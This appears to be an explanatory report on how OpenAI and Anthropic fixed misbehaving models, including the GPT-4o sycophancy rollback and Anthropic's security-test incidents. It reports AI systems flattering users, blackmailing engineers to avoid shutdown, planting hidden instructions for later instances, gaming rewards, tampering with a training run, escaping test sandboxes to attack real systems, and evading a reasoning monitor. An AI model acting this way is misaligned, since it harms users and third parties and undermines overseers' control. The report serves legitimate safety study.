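GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause of the goblin habit. It never had a Nerdy setting, but it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. For Codex, OpenAI therefore added a prompt instruction never to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction in full. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the habit back, which works because the habit is still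 in the weights.

OpenAI found the cause by comparing outputs and rewards, and does not report editing individual weights. The evidence for this cause is good, but retraining the same model without the suspect reward would have tested it more directly. OpenAI also gives no figures for a later model trained on the filtered data without that reward, so the evidence for a lasting repair is weaker than the evidence for the cause.

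### Withdrawing an update

OpenAI had dealt with a more serious failure a year earlier. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. Late that night, OpenAI tried to reduce the harm quickly by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

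OpenAI could do all this before it understood the cause. In its early assessment, several changes that had each looked beneficial separately seemed to have together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. One of these changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. In a shorter account a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

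The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could confirm their impression, and it released the update. It later called this the wrong decision. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would treat behavioural problems as reasons to block a launch.

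A rollback is fairly predictable because people have already used the old version. But it removes any improvements in the update, which in this case was meant to make better use of memory and newer data. It also requires an earlier version without the failure. A rollback would have been much less attractive for the goblin habit, which had grown over several generations of models, because returning to a version from before the habit would have meant giving up everything else the later models did better.

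### Speed, reach and permanence

| Remedy | When it takes effect | What it reaches | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt instruction | Within hours | Products that include the instruction | Until someone removes it |
| Filter | Once the developer has built and tested it | Outputs or actions that it recognises | While it is running |
| Rollback | About a day for GPT-4o | Everything the update changed, good or bad | Until a later update brings the failure back |
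| Fine-tuning | After training, testing and release | Whatever the model generalises from the examples | In that model's weights, unless later training undoes it |
| Changed data or rewards | With the next model | Any behaviour they influence | As long as later training keeps the change |

The faster remedies are useful even when a developer plans a slower one. OpenAI's Sunday-night prompt reduced the harm while engineers prepared the rollback, and the rollback gave the company time to investigate the training. A mistaken prompt is also easier to undo than a mistaken change to a reward, which may go unnoticed until the next model is ready.

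The time it takes to notice a failure can matter more than the time it takes to apply a fix. OpenAI recognised the sycophancy within days, but about four months passed between its first check for goblins and the retirement of the Nerdy personality. Users helped to expose both problems. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to search users' responses for signs of unknown failures.

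OpenAI also has a new policy of publishing cases of misbehaviour whether or not it has explained or mitigated them, Pearl (2026) reports in *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'*. One of the first six disclosures concerned an unreleased model that wrote summaries of its work for later instances of itself to continue from. In 27 cases during training, it planted instructions for those instances in the summaries.

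### Training Claude not to blackmail

Anthropic has published more detail on whether a repair lasted. In simulated tests, its Claude Opus 4 model blackmailed engineers in up to 96% of runs to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a blackmail rate of zero on this test.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for the model's misbehaviour. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded it, other training might have encouraged it, or the safety training might not have covered the kind of situation in which it occurred. They concluded that the third was largely responsible. Almost all of the safety training had consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. When it acted as an agent in a dramatic scenario, it apparently relied on what it had learned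 from its initial training text, which includes science fiction about dangerous AI. In a related test of whether the model would sabotage research, it behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in scenarios much like the tests, but misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when they instead trained the model on new answers that also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well.

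They then tried examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. These looked quite different from the tests, but three million tokens of them improved the test results as much as about 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the tests. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

The broader assessment matters because training on near-copies of a test can improve the score without repairing much else. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. In fact-editing terms, the repair worked on its target but did not generalise well. It also made the test less useful for detecting the underlying problem.

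In experiments on a smaller model, the gains from better safety data lasted through further reinforcement learning. This supports the researchers' explanation, because if reinforcement learning had caused the problem, more of it should have made the behaviour worse. The successful repairs are weaker evidence, since adding good examples might suppress a behaviour whatever its cause.

A score of zero on the original test also doesn't mean that the wider problem is fixed. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) built new simulated scenarios for *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* and found related failures in models from several companies. These included Claude models that interfered with a training run without permission, although they told the team they had done so.

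Fine-tuning can also damage abilities that nobody tests. In an August 2026 experiment, Claude devised training methods to reduce narrow alignment failures. Anthropic rejected methods only if they harmed abilities in a limited set chosen in advance, and it acknowledges that the methods it accepted may have harmed other abilities.

### After the security-test incidents

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The models had to find a secret hidden on a target machine. They were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's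 database.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes changes both outside and inside the models. The company paused its security tests, moved the riskiest ones to better-isolated systems and added a classifier that checks the model's actions as it works. The classifier is in effect a failure predictor that can also stop the model. If it detects an attempt to escape the test environment, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

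Anthropic also asked outside testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", not as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". A false claim about the environment may have led Claude to doubt that the systems it reached were real.

The changes to training had started months before the incidents. In reinforcement learning, a model practises in environments, which are tasks with a way of scoring the result. Some reward cheating, and some are impossible to complete honestly. In February, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding many caveats to earn a reward for honesty. The company threw away three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. This rollback happened before the failure could reach users.

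In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and reinstated them only after fixing them. However, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

To test whether such flaws could cause serious misbehaviour, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Before this training, the model did not misbehave to the same degree, and neither did several public Claude models. The experiment supports cleaning up the environments, but it does not establish that flaws in them caused the incidents with Mythos 5.

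Anthropic first described the incidents as mainly operational failures, because the models had repeatedly said they were in a simulation. After a follow-up investigation in September, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards believing this, and that they had been reckless. It could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning. It appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on, so the training environments did not seem to be rewarding it directly.

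The most useful evidence came from rerunning parts of the incidents with altered information. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. The next table shows how often the model interacted with the company's system in replays of the incident.

| Information added | Interacted with the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was real | 67% |
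| A notice on the system forbidding access | 23% |
| A forceful instruction from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Opus 4.7 had already recognised that the company was real but assumed that it had permission, so an explicit limit in the prompt might have prevented this incident. Mythos 5 was harder to stop, as it usually continued when the researchers strengthened the evidence that it was not in a simulation, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Its activations gave only weak evidence that its stated beliefs differed from its internal state.

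In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic thinks better training environments explain the improvement, and found that adding environments designed to teach good behaviour reduced biased reasoning. But Mythos 5 was unusually bad even compared with older models, so some of the drop may reflect a poor starting point. The newer models also took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so it is hard to say how often they would act harmfully on the real internet.

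When Anthropic tested the monitors on the original incidents, the new real-time ones caught the behaviour reliably. Another set, which reviews the model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident. It relied on the model's mistaken reasoning that the environment was simulated, which shows that a failure predictor based on a model's own explanation can repeat the model's mistake.

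### Why published repair methods go unused

None of the remedies that OpenAI and Anthropic describe in these cases resembles Arachne or ROME. You et al. say that industry has not adopted the published methods for repairing classifiers. They cite an interview study in which developers distrust the published test results and fear that a repair aimed at accuracy will damage robustness, fairness or compatibility with the previous version. The comparison of 16 methods found damage of this kind.

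The original study, *Navigating the Testing of Evolving Deep Learning Systems* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025), is based on interviews with 22 developers from a range of fields. It mainly covers how they test systems that keep changing, not just how they repair them. So few interviews can show why some developers avoid these methods, but not how many companies do.

*An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (Zohra and Johnson, 2025) reports preliminary findings from interviews with four academic researchers, one of whom also had industry experience. They had tools for tracking a network's behaviour, but these gave little help with finding causes. One interviewee had noticed that a model did badly on names that sounded as if they came from a particular ethnic group. The remedy was to find more data with such names and retrain the model. Another interviewee doubted that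 a single tool for testing, debugging and repair would stay useful as datasets changed.

Frequent releases give companies another reason to prefer changing data or rewards. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about six months after GPT-5.1. An edit to one model's weights would not automatically carry over to a newly trained model, so developers would have to find the right weights and test the edit again. A corrected reward or a cleaned dataset can be used for every later model.

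Model editing is also poorly suited to most of these failures. ROME and its successors change what a model says about one subject, whereas sycophancy and goblins appeared in answers about all kinds of subjects. Editing is better suited to false statements about a person, but in the Holmen case the reported change was a web search, not an edit. None of these accounts documents a company using model editing in a product, although one could do so without announcing it.
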